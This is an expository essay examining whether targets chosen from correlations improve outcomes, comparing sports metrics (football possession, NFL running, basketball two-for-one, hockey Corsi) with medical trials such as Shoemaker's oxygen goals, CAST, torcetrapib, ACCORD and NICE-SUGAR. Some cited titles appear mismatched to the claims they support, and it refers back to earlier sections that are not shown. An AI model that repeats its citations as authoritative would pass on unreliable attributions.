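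Collet's 2013 study covered both seasons and single matches in five European leagues and several international tournaments. Possession and passing predicted success across a league season. In single matches they were poor predictors once Collet accounted for team quality and home advantage, and in league matches more possession consistently had a negative effect. In the Champions League possession made almost no difference. Collet concluded that much of the success of possession football came from the strength of the elite teams that played it.

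The Premier League data show that team strength affects possession. The top six teams averaged 59% possession against the other fourteen but only 50% against each other. The other fourteen averaged 50% against each other and 41% against the top six. Both groups therefore had nine percentage points less possession against top-six opponents. Season averages combine this effect of strength with any effect of possession itself, and Allen and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

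Collet's negative result doesn't prove that keeping the ball does harm, either. Adjusting for team quality doesn't account for the score during the match, and a team that goes ahead may defend and let its opponents have the ball. Being behind would then increase a team's possession, which would make possession look worse than it is.

Poli and colleagues also mention this habit of leading teams, and it may help to explain a striking difference between divisions. These are the average goal differences of teams with at least 60% possession:

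| Country | Top division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| England | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| Italy | +0.81 | −0.10 |
| France | +0.68 | −0.14 |
| Germany | +0.65 | −0.33 |
| Spain | +0.65 | −0.33 |

Poli and colleagues describe the second divisions as balanced leagues with relatively few goals. If team strength explains most of the correlation, we would expect it to weaken where teams are more equal, as it does here. But the study didn't adjust for strength or for the score during the match, so possession may instead be less useful in these leagues. It would also be risky to base a rule on the study's finding that a real advantage begins at about 57% possession, because it may be that only teams much stronger than their opponents get that much of the ball.

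World Cups give contradictory results on possession. According to FIFA's *The relationship between possession and winning* (2023), teams with less of the ball at the men's tournament in 2022 won 26 matches and averaged 1.45 points per game, while teams with more of it won 23 and averaged 1.31. At the women's tournament in 2023, teams with more of the ball won 38 matches and teams with less won 13. If possession made no difference, chance could easily produce the men's result but not the women's. Team strength, which FIFA didn't adjust for, could explain the women's result, since *Effect of team quality on offensive playing style and ball possessions development* found that the ten highest-ranked teams at that tournament had longer possessions with more passes. FIFA's *Concluding the relationship at the two tournaments* suggests that the differences are probably temporary, because teams keep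 adapting to each other's tactics. If so, a rule drawn from one tournament could be out of date by the next.

Newer studies haven't resolved the disagreement. Johnson, Hales and Pitts (2026), in *Playing surface, match outcomes, and formation usage patterns in Major League Soccer*, analysed 3,383 matches. Home teams had about 52% of the ball and won about half their matches, while away teams had about 48% and won about a quarter. Playing at home could therefore make possession correlate with winning even if possession had no effect, so a comparison has to allow for home advantage.

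*Space-Creating versus Dead Possession* (Choi, 2026) reports a correlation of +0.40 between possession and points at the 2026 men's World Cup. Choi also tried to separate useful possession from harmless passing. In 71 cases, a team had more than 55% of the ball. In 63 of these, the team also threatened the goal more than a typical team did, and the average was 2.24 points. In the other eight, it was 1.00. Eight cases are very few, and Choi's measure of threat gives credit for good shots, so we would expect it to correlate with better results. Still, a rule requiring a minimum share of possession would treat both groups alike, and teams could probably meet it more easily by passing the ball around in their own half than by threatening the goal. Germany had 73% of the ball against Paraguay at that tournament, drew 1–1 and went out on penalties.

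None of these studies involved a coach changing possession on purpose. Ruiz-Menárguez and Badiella (2026), in *The Impact of Formations on Football Matches Using Double Machine Learning*, come closer, because coaches do choose the formation (the number of players in defence, midfield and attack). They used more than 22,000 matches and adjusted for home advantage, league position, earlier results and other factors. They trained one model to predict the result from those factors and another to predict the formations from them, then checked whether the two models' errors were related.

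Attacking formations had clearly more possession against defensive ones. Their effect on goals was small. Only three pairs of formations differed significantly, by 0.11 to 0.17 goals per match. By comparison, playing at home added 0.285 goals. A coach can therefore choose a formation that raises possession but has little effect on the result. This is a weak test of possession itself, because average possession ranged only from about 48% to 52% between formations, and such a small change might have little effect on goals even if possession helps. A formation can also affect goals in ways other than through possession.

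### Teams that run because they are winning

In American football, a team can advance by running with the ball or by passing it. Commentators often say that a team has to run well to win, and they have figures to support this. In 2003 and 2004, National Football League (NFL) teams won 75% of the games in which one of their players ran for at least 100 yards, but only 46% of those in which one of their players passed for at least 300 yards.

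But a team that is ahead has good reasons to run, because running uses up time and carries less risk of losing the ball. A team that is behind has to pass, because passing gains ground faster and an incomplete pass stops the clock. In the 2005 season, teams that led at half-time had passed for 126 yards in the first half, compared with 92 for their opponents. In the second half, the same teams passed for 85 yards and their opponents for 124.

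Using only first-half statistics removes much of this problem, because teams rarely start protecting a lead that early. An analysis of the 256 regular-season games of 2005 predicted the winner first from the two teams' whole-game statistics and then from their first-half statistics. It allowed for differences between teams and for turnovers, penalties and sacks (tackles of the passer behind the line). The table gives the change in the chance of winning for each ten-yard advantage.

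| Statistics used | Ten more yards running | Ten more yards passing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game | +2.3 percentage points | +0.6 (not significant) |
| First half | +1.3 (not significant) | +2.6 percentage points |

Running appears to matter most in whole-game figures, but passing does in first-half figures. A coach who relied on the whole-game correlation would have called more runs and fewer passes, even though passing helped to build leads.

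The first-half estimate for running is still positive, and with one season of data it is too imprecise to show that running has no effect. Yards also measure how well a tactic worked, not how often a team tried it. A team ordered to pass more wouldn't necessarily gain the same yards per attempt, because opponents who expect a pass can defend against it.

Defenders of running sometimes argue that it helps later in a game by wearing opponents down. Bates College's *‘Establish the run’ for Super Bowl success* (2018) describes how Paul Shea and Jared Quenzel tested this with 429 NFL games between 1994 and 2012 that were tied at half-time. Neither team had a lead to protect at that point, and any points that running had already produced were part of the tied score. If running had a delayed benefit, teams that had run more in the first half should have won more often. Shea and Quenzel found no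 evidence that they did, and they advise running only when the expected gain justifies the risk.

Looking only at tied games has a drawback, because a team that ran badly and still tied the game must have done something else well. This selection could hide a small benefit or cost, but the result is hard to reconcile with the large advantage commentators claim.

### The two-for-one in basketball

A basketball tactic called the *two-for-one* is easier to study, because the decision comes at a known moment and the result follows within a minute. In the National Basketball Association (NBA), a team has 24 seconds to shoot after it gains the ball. If a team gains the ball with about 40 seconds left in a period and shoots quickly, its opponents will probably have to shoot before time runs out, and the team can then attack again. If it waits, the opponents are likely to have the last shot.

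In *The Causal Effect of the Two-For-One Strategy in the National Basketball Association*, Sasan and Swartzentruber (2025) studied two seasons of games. They defined an opportunity as gaining the ball with 35 to 43 seconds left in one of the first three periods. They counted the team as attempting the tactic if it shot or drew a foul with at least 28 seconds left. They found about 2,000 attempts and 1,000 cases in which the team held the ball. The outcome was the change in the team's lead or deficit by the end of the period.

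A plain comparison would be biased, partly because teams attempt the tactic more often when they have more time left. Sasan and Swartzentruber estimated the probability e that a team would attempt it, given the time left, the score, the players on court and the betting odds. They gave each attempt a weight of 1/e and each non-attempt a weight of 1/(1 − e). If 80% of teams in some situation attempt the tactic, an attempt there gets a weight of 1.25 and a non-attempt a weight of 5, so the two groups have equal total weight. They combined this weighting with a second model that predicts the outcome directly. The combined estimate is reliable if either model is right, provided no important confounder is missing.

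They found that attempting the two-for-one improved a team's margin by 0.66 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.83. With other reasonable time limits, the estimates were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 points. The result would still be statistically significant if an unmeasured factor, such as advice from the coach, raised the odds of an attempt by 35%, but not if it raised them by more than 40%.

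This is better evidence for a rule than any of the possession studies, but it probably overstates what an order to shoot early would achieve. A player who sees an open shot with 31 seconds left takes it, which counts as an attempt. A team that never gets a good shot may hold the ball past the 28-second mark and count as a non-attempt. Sasan and Swartzentruber had no data on players' positions to show how difficult each shot was. They also left out turnovers, because they couldn't tell whether the team had been hurrying. An order to shoot early every time would lead to some shots that players now sensibly decline, and some turnovers from rushing.

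### Shot attempts in ice hockey

Hockey analysts often judge a team by its share of all shot attempts in a game, a measure called Corsi. It includes shots that miss or that an opponent blocks. The NHL, North America's main professional league, describes attempts as the best proxy for puck possession. Teams with more attempts had tended to win. By 2014, several clubs had hired analysts and were paying attention to the measure.

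TSN's *For the teams paying attention analytics continue to add real value* quotes the writer Seth Partnow, who expected the measure to lose its value once teams concentrated on taking as many shots as possible instead of trying to score. Barry Trotz, then coach of the Washington Capitals, complained that a player could improve the figure with a hopeless shot from far away.

Russian Machine Never Breaks' *No, players cannot 'game' Corsi* (2016) replies that a hopeless shot usually gives the puck to the opponents, who then make their own attempts. Suppose a team and its opponents have 50 attempts each, and the team adds 10 hopeless ones. If these have no other effect, the team's share of all attempts rises from 50% to 54.5% (60/110). If each leads to one extra attempt by the opponents, the share stays at 50% (60/120). Counting both sides' attempts therefore makes the measure harder to manipulate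 than a simple count of shots.

The reply is weaker for a player near the opponents' goal who shoots from a poor angle instead of passing to a teammate in a better position. Such a shot does little harm on the measure but may waste a good chance. TSN argues that teams have no reason to play this way, because a goal counts the same from any distance and teams want goals.

The data on whether the correlation weakened are thin. An article in Wharton Magazine compared teams' share of shot attempts with their points per game, season by season. In 2015–16 the relationship was weaker than before, and for the first time in eight seasons it wasn't statistically significant. But the season was only about two-thirds complete, and the relationship had been nearly as weak in the shortened 2012–13 season. The article also describes the Montreal Canadiens, who hired an analyst and won their first nine games,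 then began to lose while still taking plenty of shots. An injury to their best goaltender is enough to explain much of the decline.

Hockey Analysis' *Are changes in NHL Shot Data Tracking hiding that teams are getting* (2025) found that the share of attempts that were on goal, with five skaters on each side, fell from 55.2% in 2021–22 to 46.6% in 2024–25. This looks more like what the critics predicted, but it doesn't show that players were shooting carelessly to improve their figures, because the league changed how it recorded shots during this period and defenders also blocked more of them at first.

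Players were probably also under little pressure to do so. *The Future of Hockey Analytics*, published by The Hockey Writers, reports that TSN asked 18 players in 2017 whether they knew their Corsi percentage from the previous season, and none did. The Chicago Sun-Times reported in 2021 that there was no documented case of a player deliberately manipulating the measure, although Corsi comes up in contract negotiations. Hockey therefore shows that people can use a measure for years without it obviously failing when most players are still trying to win. It provides little evidence about what would happen if players' pay depended mainly on the measure and they searched hard for ways to raise it.

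### An experiment on possession

Almost all of this evidence is observational. Researchers can adjust for team strength, home advantage and the score, but nobody has randomly chosen which professional teams must keep the ball and then counted wins.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether aiming for more possession improves results. Before each match, a coin flip selects one of the two teams, and its coach must aim for at least 60% possession by any legal means. The other team gets no instruction. Because the selection is random, the selected teams would be equal to their opponents on average, so their average goal difference would be zero if the instruction had no effect.

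Goal difference has a variance of about 3 in Ruiz-Menárguez and Badiella's data. The rule of thumb used earlier for blood pressure trials applies here with 8 in place of 16, because this trial compares one average with zero instead of comparing two groups. The trial would need 8 × 3 / 0.2² = 600 matches to detect an effect of 0.2 goals, which is somewhat less than home advantage.

The analysis would have to include every selected team, whether or not it reached 60%. Excluding the teams that failed would mostly exclude weak ones, so team strength would confound the result again. The trial should also last long enough for coaches to try different ways of complying and for opponents to respond. A second group of teams could be required to reach the target in the opponents' half, which would show whether the result changes when teams can't reach it more easily in their own half.

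Professional clubs probably wouldn't agree to this, but youth leagues might. Researchers already run similar small experiments in training. In *Changing Rules and Configurations During Soccer Small-Sided and Conditioned Games*, 20 young players played 36 short games; their task was to keep the ball in some and to advance to a target in others. The experiment measured the players' tactical behavior, not whether keeping the ball helped them win.

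## Does it matter how, and in whom, a target is reached? Evidence from medicine

Coaches almost never choose at random who must follow their rule, but doctors often do. Several times since the 1980s, doctors have noticed that patients who do well share some measurable state, made that state a target, and then chosen at random which patients to treat towards it. Comparing deaths between those patients and the rest shows whether the target helped. If it didn't, the comparison can also give clues about whether the problem was the state, the treatment or the choice of patients.

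### Survivors' values as targets

The surgeon William Shoemaker monitored high-risk patients before, during and after major operations, using a catheter in the artery that leads to the lungs. The *cardiac index* is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute for each square metre of body surface. Two other quantities follow from it:

- Oxygen delivery = cardiac index × oxygen content of arterial blood
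- Oxygen consumption = cardiac index × (oxygen content of arterial blood − oxygen content of returning venous blood)

Donati, Domizi and colleagues (2013) recount in *From Macrohemodynamic to the Microcirculation* that patients with better outcomes had a cardiac index, oxygen delivery and oxygen consumption that were higher than other patients' and far higher than normal. Shoemaker made these values into goals: a cardiac index above 4.5 litres, oxygen delivery above 600 ml and oxygen consumption above 170 ml, each per minute per square metre. A normal cardiac index is 2.5 to 3.5 litres per minute per square metre, according to *Hemodynamic monitoring* by Mirus, Saugel and Spieth (2026).

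Shoemaker had a causal theory as well as a correlation. Surgery raises the body's need for oxygen, and he proposed that survivors meet this need by pumping more blood. *Role of oxygen debt in the development of organ failure* estimates surgical patients' oxygen debt, the total shortfall in the oxygen they took up over time. The maximum debt averaged 33 litres per square metre in the 64 patients who died, 22 in the 31 who survived organ failure, and 9 in the 158 who survived without major complications. In a randomized trial, patients whom doctors kept at the high values had a debt of 7.6 litres, compared with 17.3 for the others.

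Shoemaker's main test of the targets was *Prospective trial of supranormal values of survivors as therapeutic goals* (1988). In its randomized part, two control groups received conventional treatment, one with a pulmonary artery catheter and one with a simpler catheter. In a third group, doctors aimed for the survivors' values, starting before the operation. Donati and colleagues report that 28% of patients died in the control groups and 4% in the third group, whose patients also had fewer complications and spent less time in intensive care.

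*Sequence of physiologic patterns in surgical septic shock* reported on 300 patients with septic shock, in which an infection makes the circulation fail. It recommended a cardiac index above 5.5 litres and oxygen delivery above 1,000 ml because the 85 survivors had similar values.

### The same values in intensive care

Doctors then began to use high targets for all kinds of critically ill patients. Gattinoni, Carlesso and Santini (2015) object in *Physiology versus evidence-based guidance for critical care practice* that the theory came simply from observing that survivors of major surgery had a higher cardiac index, and that there was no solid physiological reason to extend it to all of intensive care.

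Hayes and colleagues tested the extension in 1994 on 109 patients, using Shoemaker's three goals. They gave fluids first. Nine patients reached all the goals on fluids alone, and all nine left hospital alive. They then randomly divided the other 100 into two groups of fifty. The treatment group received dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart pump harder, until they reached the goals. The control group received it only if their cardiac index was below 2.8 litres. Both groups had a predicted risk of death of 34%, but 27 patients (54%) died in hospital in the treatment group, compared with 17 (34%) in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 39.1 percentage points, so the trial is fairly good evidence of harm, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

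Dobutamine raised the patients' cardiac index and oxygen delivery but not their oxygen consumption. This can happen when damaged tissues can't take up any more oxygen. Suppose each litre of a patient's arterial blood carries 160 ml of oxygen, and the tissues can take up only 130 ml a minute per square metre of body surface. At a cardiac index of 3, delivery is 480 ml. A drug that raises the index to 5 raises delivery to 800 ml, and the patient easily meets Shoemaker's goals for cardiac index and delivery. Consumption stays at 130 ml, and the extra oxygen returns to the heart unused.

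Real patients seem to have differed in this way. Doctors treated 32 intensive-care patients towards the same three goals. Fifteen patients reached all three within a day, and 14 of them survived. The other 17 never reached all three, and 16 of them died, although 11 of the 17 had reached the goals for cardiac index and oxygen delivery together.

Gattinoni led a much larger trial for the SvO2 Collaborative Group (SvO2 is the oxygen saturation of venous blood). *A trial of goal-oriented hemodynamic therapy in critically ill patients* (1995) randomly assigned 762 patients in 56 intensive care units to one of three targets.

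| Target | Patients | Reached the target | Died in intensive care | Died within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cardiac index | 252 | 94.3% | 48.4% | 62.3% |
| High cardiac index | 253 | 44.9% | 48.6% | 61.7% |
| Normal venous oxygen saturation | 257 | 66.7% | 52.1% | 63.8% |

The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. Fewer than half the patients in the second group reached the high value, so the doctors arguably never enforced it properly. However, the trial also compared only the patients who had reached their targets, and still found no significant difference in deaths. This comparison should favour the hardest target, because sicker patients are less likely to reach it.

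### Reaching the values and being made to reach them

A smaller trial, on patients in shock from bleeding after severe injuries, shows most clearly how the correlation can mislead. *Endpoints of resuscitation of critically injured patients* (2000) randomly assigned 40 patients to Shoemaker-style values and 35 to normal ones, and treatment began as soon as they arrived. Of the first group, 70% reached the high values. So did 40% of the second group, although nobody was aiming for them. The published percentages imply these counts:

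| | Reached the high values | Did not reach them | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated towards high values | 0 deaths in 28 | 6 deaths in 12 | 6 deaths in 40 (15%) |
| Treated towards normal values | 0 deaths in 14 | 4 deaths in 21 | 4 deaths in 35 (11%) |
| Both groups | 0 deaths in 42 | 10 deaths in 33 (30%) | 10 deaths in 75 |

No patient with the high values died, while 30% of the others did. The treatment moved many patients into the left-hand column, but we can't detect that it saved any lives. A doctor who saw only the bottom row would miss this and want every patient in that column.

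We can work out roughly who those patients were if we assume that the treatment never stopped anyone from reaching the high values. About 40% of patients would then have reached them without treatment, another 30% reached them only because of it, and the last 30% could not reach them at all. In the treated group, half of this last set died. The control group should contain ten or eleven such patients, and at the same death rate about five of them would have died. The whole control group had only four deaths, which leaves none among the patients whom the treatment would have brought into the range. Such patients would apparently have survived without it.

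With only 75 patients, these counts could easily be off by several deaths, and the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. But the counts fit the trial's conclusion that patients who can reach the high values are more likely to live, however doctors treat them. The values would then be a sign of *physiological reserve*, the spare capacity that lets a body respond to injury, and reserve would be the confounder. Being under 40 was the only independent predictor of reaching the values.

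### A split between surgery and intensive care

If reserve were the only explanation, the targets should have failed in surgery too. *Meta-analysis of hemodynamic optimization* (Poeze, Greve and Ramsay, 2005) combined 30 randomized trials with a total of 5,733 patients. Some trials used Shoemaker's goals and others used milder ones. The table gives the relative risk of death, with 95% confidence intervals.

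| Patients | Shoemaker's goals | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Around surgery or after injury | 0.41 (0.29–0.59) | 0.84 (0.64–1.10) |
| Sepsis or organ failure | 1.00 (0.90–1.11) | 0.93 (0.83–1.05) |

In the surgical and injured patients, pursuing Shoemaker's goals cut deaths by more than half and saved one life for about every ten patients treated. In patients whose organs were already failing, pursuing the same goals did not reduce deaths. A rule drawn from survivors of surgery therefore seemed to work only in patients like them.

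The figure of 0.41 probably overstates the benefit. Half of the 30 trials had 75 patients or fewer, and only three had adequate blinding. Poeze and colleagues conclude that trial quality did not matter in the surgical group, but their estimates for that group are 0.27 for the lower-quality trials and 0.60 for the higher-quality ones, which would still be a large benefit.

Later trials of related targets in surgery have not found a benefit. Funcke, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiac index-guided therapy to maintain optimised postinduction cardiac index in high-risk patients*, measured each patient's cardiac index just after anaesthesia began, gave fluids if needed, and then used fluids and dobutamine to hold the index at that level during the operation and for eight hours afterwards. Of these patients, 55% had moderate or severe complications, compared with 46% of those who had routine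 care. Another trial, with 2,498 older patients, used the heart's output to guide fluids and added a low dose of a stimulating drug. Infections were equally common in both groups, but 3.0% of the treated patients had an acute cardiac event within a day, compared with 1.7% of the others.

Neither trial aimed for Shoemaker's high values (the median target in the trial by Funcke and colleagues was only 2.6 litres), so their results don't directly refute the 1988 trial. Routine surgical care may also have improved since the 1980s, leaving less room for any target to improve outcomes. Mirus and colleagues think high targets may still be defensible for selected high-risk surgical patients, but note that recent studies have not confirmed the clear benefit Shoemaker reported.

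### Reserve, timing or the drug

The usual explanation of the split is that a high value means something different when a body with reserve reaches it than when a drug forces it. The nine patients in Hayes and colleagues' study who needed only fluids fit this explanation well. But the explanation combines two claims, that healthy people reach the values more easily and that the drug does harm, and the evidence for each is different.

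Reserve can explain why a target fails to help patients, but not why it would kill them. If the target were only a sign of health, enforcing it should leave death rates equal in the two groups. So if the extra deaths in the trial by Hayes and colleagues were not due to chance, the treatment caused them. Donati and colleagues report that intensive-care doctors worried about this, because overfilling the circulation and driving the heart with dobutamine can deprive the heart muscle of oxygen or disturb its rhythm.

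However, in surgery the drug may be the better way to reach the target. *Prospective, randomized trial comparing fluids and dobutamine optimization of oxygen delivery* (Lobo et al., 2006) set the same goal, oxygen delivery above 600 ml, for 50 high-risk patients. Half were to reach it with fluids alone and half with fluids and dobutamine. Cardiovascular complications occurred in 52% of the fluids group and 16% of the dobutamine group. Within 60 days, seven patients in the fluids group and two in the dobutamine group had died, but this difference could be due to chance.

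This is one of the few experiments that compare two routes to the same medical target, but it doesn't separate the effect of the route from the effect of reaching the target. During surgery, 84% of the dobutamine group reached the goal, compared with 28% of the fluids group. The drug may have helped by getting patients to the target, or in some other way. The trial also stopped at half its planned size because the difference in complications was already large, and early stopping tends to exaggerate effects.

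Donati and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. A surgeon knows when the injury will happen and can start treatment beforehand, whereas the SvO2 trial enrolled patients up to 48 hours after they entered intensive care. According to Poeze and colleagues, delay could matter because tissues that go short of oxygen for long enough suffer irreversible cell damage, and more oxygen no longer helps. The trauma trial doesn't fit this explanation well, since treatment there started immediately and still didn't reduce deaths.

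Gattinoni and colleagues suggest instead that the benefit depends on how much patients need the treatment. Patients entering the SvO2 trial had a venous oxygen saturation close to the 70% target, so the constraint was almost met before treatment began, and on average they weren't short of oxygen. In 2001, Rivers and colleagues enrolled patients with severe sepsis whose saturation was around 50%, treated them early towards 70%, and reported a large improvement in survival. Three later trials of the same protocol enrolled patients who already averaged 70% or more, and found no benefit. Gattinoni's explanation is useful because a doctor can check for need before treating anyone, but nobody has tested it in one randomised trial that included both patients with low saturation and patients near the target.

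### Drugs that reached the target and killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave drugs that suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers tested this practice by first confirming that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigning the patient to continue the drug or receive a placebo.

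NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other cardiac causes killed 17 and 5, respectively.

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as required, so weak enforcement can't explain the failure. If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference to deaths. The drugs must have done harm in some other way, as in the earlier algebra of the surrogate paradox, though the researchers could not establish how. Non-fatal problems such as heart failure and new heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder trouble would have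 had no warning.

Torcetrapib gives a similar result, and its side effects are better recorded. The drug lowers LDL cholesterol and raises HDL cholesterol, which is higher in people who have fewer heart attacks. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 7,533 patients received torcetrapib with a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and 7,534 received the statin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), 1.2% of that group died, compared with 0.8% of the statin-only group, and 6.2% had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0%. The organizers stopped the trial early.

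Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 4.5 mm Hg more than the statin alone did. Based on the slope across the blood pressure trials, such a rise would cause about 11% more major cardiovascular events and 6% more deaths. The actual increases were 25% and 58%, even though the better cholesterol levels should have lowered both. Blood pressure can therefore explain only part of the harm.

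In the trial's own analysis, patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9% against 1.5%). This seemed to rule out higher blood pressure as the cause of harm, but it is only a correlation among patients, and those whose pressure didn't rise may have had weaker hearts. The same caution applies to the other suspected cause, the hormone aldosterone, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. Patients whose potassium fell died more often, but the trial hadn't randomized changes in potassium either.

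A second drug of the same class helps to separate the effect of cholesterol levels from the effect of how they are reached. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, found that evacetrapib also improved cholesterol levels. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had had one of the cardiovascular events the trial counted. The simplest reading of the two trials is that torcetrapib did some harm of its own, and that changing cholesterol in this way brought little benefit to offset that harm.

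### Blood sugar: how low, how fast and in whom

Among people with diabetes, those with higher blood sugar have more heart disease. Doctors track average blood sugar over recent months with HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin that has sugar attached. The ACCORD trial assigned 10,251 people with long-standing type 2 diabetes to a target HbA1c of either below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports 257 deaths under the strict target and 203 under the looser one, or about 5% and 4% of each group. The organizers stopped the strict treatment after about three and a half years.

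Another trial, ADVANCE, brought its intensive group to the same HbA1c as ACCORD's without the extra deaths. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* sets the two side by side:

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 |
| Median HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| HbA1c at the end, strict and standard treatment | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% |
| Deaths under strict treatment | 22% more | 7% fewer (not significant) |
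| Severe low blood sugar, strict and standard treatment | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% |

Patients in both trials ended at the same level, so the level alone can't explain the difference in outcomes. ACCORD changed its patients' level about twice as much, by 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.8. In ADVANCE, doctors took three years to reach the target, according to *Estimation of individual beneficial and adverse effects of intensive glucose control*. These facts favour the view that the strength of the intervention matters. But patients weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and those in ACCORD had been diabetic for longer.

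The most obvious possible explanation is *hypoglycaemia*, or dangerously low blood sugar. Cummings and Kritchevsky (2022), in *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, conclude more broadly that intensive treatment must have had effects outside the path from blood sugar to heart disease. However, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that the independent predictors of death in later analyses of ACCORD included a high HbA1c at the start and self-reported nerve damage.

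The evidence is mixed on whether the strict target was wrong only for some patients. *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* reports that in ACCORD, patients without earlier heart disease and those whose HbA1c started below 8% did better on the main measure of cardiovascular events. But in ADVANCE, researchers found no similar link between starting HbA1c and the treatment's effect on deaths.

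There is even a dispute about whether the treatment was harmful. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reanalyses ACCORD, adjusting for patients whose treatment changed during the trial, and concludes that intensive treatment reduced deaths. That adjustment may be the right way to estimate what the drugs do when people take them consistently. But someone choosing a target needs to know how many patients die when doctors try to meet it, and more died under the strict target.

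### From one hospital to many

High blood sugar is also common in intensive care, where patients who have it die more often. Doctors traditionally saw it as a possibly protective response to stress, according to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, but the correlation with deaths led to trials of insulin. The first, in 2001, had 1,548 patients in one hospital's surgical intensive care unit. Treating them to a blood sugar level of 80–110 mg/dL reduced deaths. In a second trial, with 1,200 medical patients at the same centre, the treatment reduced complications but not deaths. Many professional organizations recommended the practice, mainly because of these two trials, and it spread quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*.

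NICE-SUGAR then tested almost the same target in 6,104 patients at many hospitals. According to *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome*, 27.5% of the patients under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the others, or about one additional death for every 38 patients under tight control. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* reports that guidelines moved to a looser range of 140–180 mg/dL in 2009.

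The difference between the trials' comparison groups may explain much of the conflict. *Strict glycemic control to prevent surgical site infections in gastroenterological surgery* notes that the 2001 trial compared tight control with 180–200 mg/dL, while NICE-SUGAR compared it with levels below 180. Suppose that 30% of patients die at 190 mg/dL, 25% at 150 and 27% at 95. The first trial would then correctly show that tight control reduces deaths, and the second that it increases them. The correlation would be a good guide only down to moderate levels. But the trials also differed in their patients and hospitals, and neither had a third group at an intermediate level.

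Hypoglycaemia is again the main suspected cause of harm. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* reports that 23.5% of NICE-SUGAR patients without hypoglycaemia died, compared with 28.5% of those with moderate and 35.4% of those with severe hypoglycaemia. Most of the patients who had hypoglycaemia were under tight control. But sepsis and kidney or liver failure also make hypoglycaemia more likely, so some of the difference in mortality reflects how ill the patients were.

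### A stricter target that helped

A stricter threshold can also save lives. SPRINT, a US trial published in 2015, assigned 9,361 people at high cardiovascular risk but without diabetes to a systolic blood pressure target of below 120 mm Hg or below 140. After a year the groups averaged about 121 and 136. Over just more than three years, 155 of 4,678 people died under the lower target (3.3%) and 210 of 4,683 under the higher one (4.5%). Major cardiovascular events were 25% lower under the lower target, close to the 28% predicted from the slope across the blood pressure trials for a difference of 15 mm Hg.

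The lower target caused harms, including more fainting and more acute kidney injury, but they didn't cancel the benefit. Doctors could choose among several classes of drug, so the result doesn't depend on one specific way of reaching the target. It is less certain that the target suits everybody. *Severe hypoglycemia symptoms, antecedent behaviors, immediate consequences* describes ACCORD's blood pressure arm, which compared the same two thresholds in people who all had diabetes. There the lower target did not significantly reduce the trial's main outcome. The estimate was 12% fewer events, with an interval from 27% fewer to 6% more, so diabetes may have made a difference or the trial may have been too small.

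### Sorting the failures by cause

Each explanation predicts a different experimental result. If confounding produced the whole correlation, changing the state should leave deaths unchanged. If a treatment does harm by another path, a second treatment that changes the state equally should give a different result. If a threshold was set too far, an intermediate one should do better in the same patients. If a target was applied to the wrong population, the same protocol should work in some patients and fail in others. Few of these trials included the comparison needed to tell the explanations apart, so several of the causes in the table are judgements.

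| Case | Deaths, target group and comparison | Likeliest cause of failure | How settled | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen targets in surgery, 1988 | 4% and 28% | None in this trial | Later trials of milder targets found no benefit | Acting on correlation |
| Oxygen targets after injury, 2000 | 15% and 11% | Confounding by reserve | Plausible, but only 75 patients | Evidence of cause |
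| Oxygen targets with dobutamine, 1994 | 54% and 34% | Wrong population, with harm from the drug | Disputed: reserve, timing, need or drug | Evidence of cause |
| High cardiac index, SvO2 trial | 48.6% and 48.4% | Wrong population | Disputed: timing or need | Evidence of cause |
| CAST | 8.3% and 3.5% | Harm by another path | Harm clear, mechanism unknown | Evidence of cause |
| Torcetrapib | 1.2% and 0.8% | Harm by another path | Harm clear, mechanism unknown | Evidence of cause |
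| ACCORD, blood sugar | About 5% and 4% | Threshold too far or pursued too hard | Disputed: population or side effects | Limiting the push |
| NICE-SUGAR | 27.5% and 24.9% | Threshold too far | Likely, but no intermediate group | Limiting the push |
| SPRINT | 3.3% and 4.5% | None | Less certain in diabetes | Evidence of cause |

Advocates of acting on correlations can fairly cite the 1988 trial, because its targets came directly from observing survivors. But the trial itself tested how using those targets affected outcomes, and the problems arose when doctors used them in patients the trial hadn't included. SPRINT gives that view weaker support than it appears to, because it followed earlier blood pressure trials.

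NICE-SUGAR shows why demanding causal evidence isn't enough. The doctors who adopted tight control had a randomized trial that measured deaths, which is better evidence than exists for most surrogates, but it misled them about other hospitals and patients. Anyone who requires causal evidence also has to check whether it comes from people like those the rule will affect, and whether it compares the new threshold with the one already in use.

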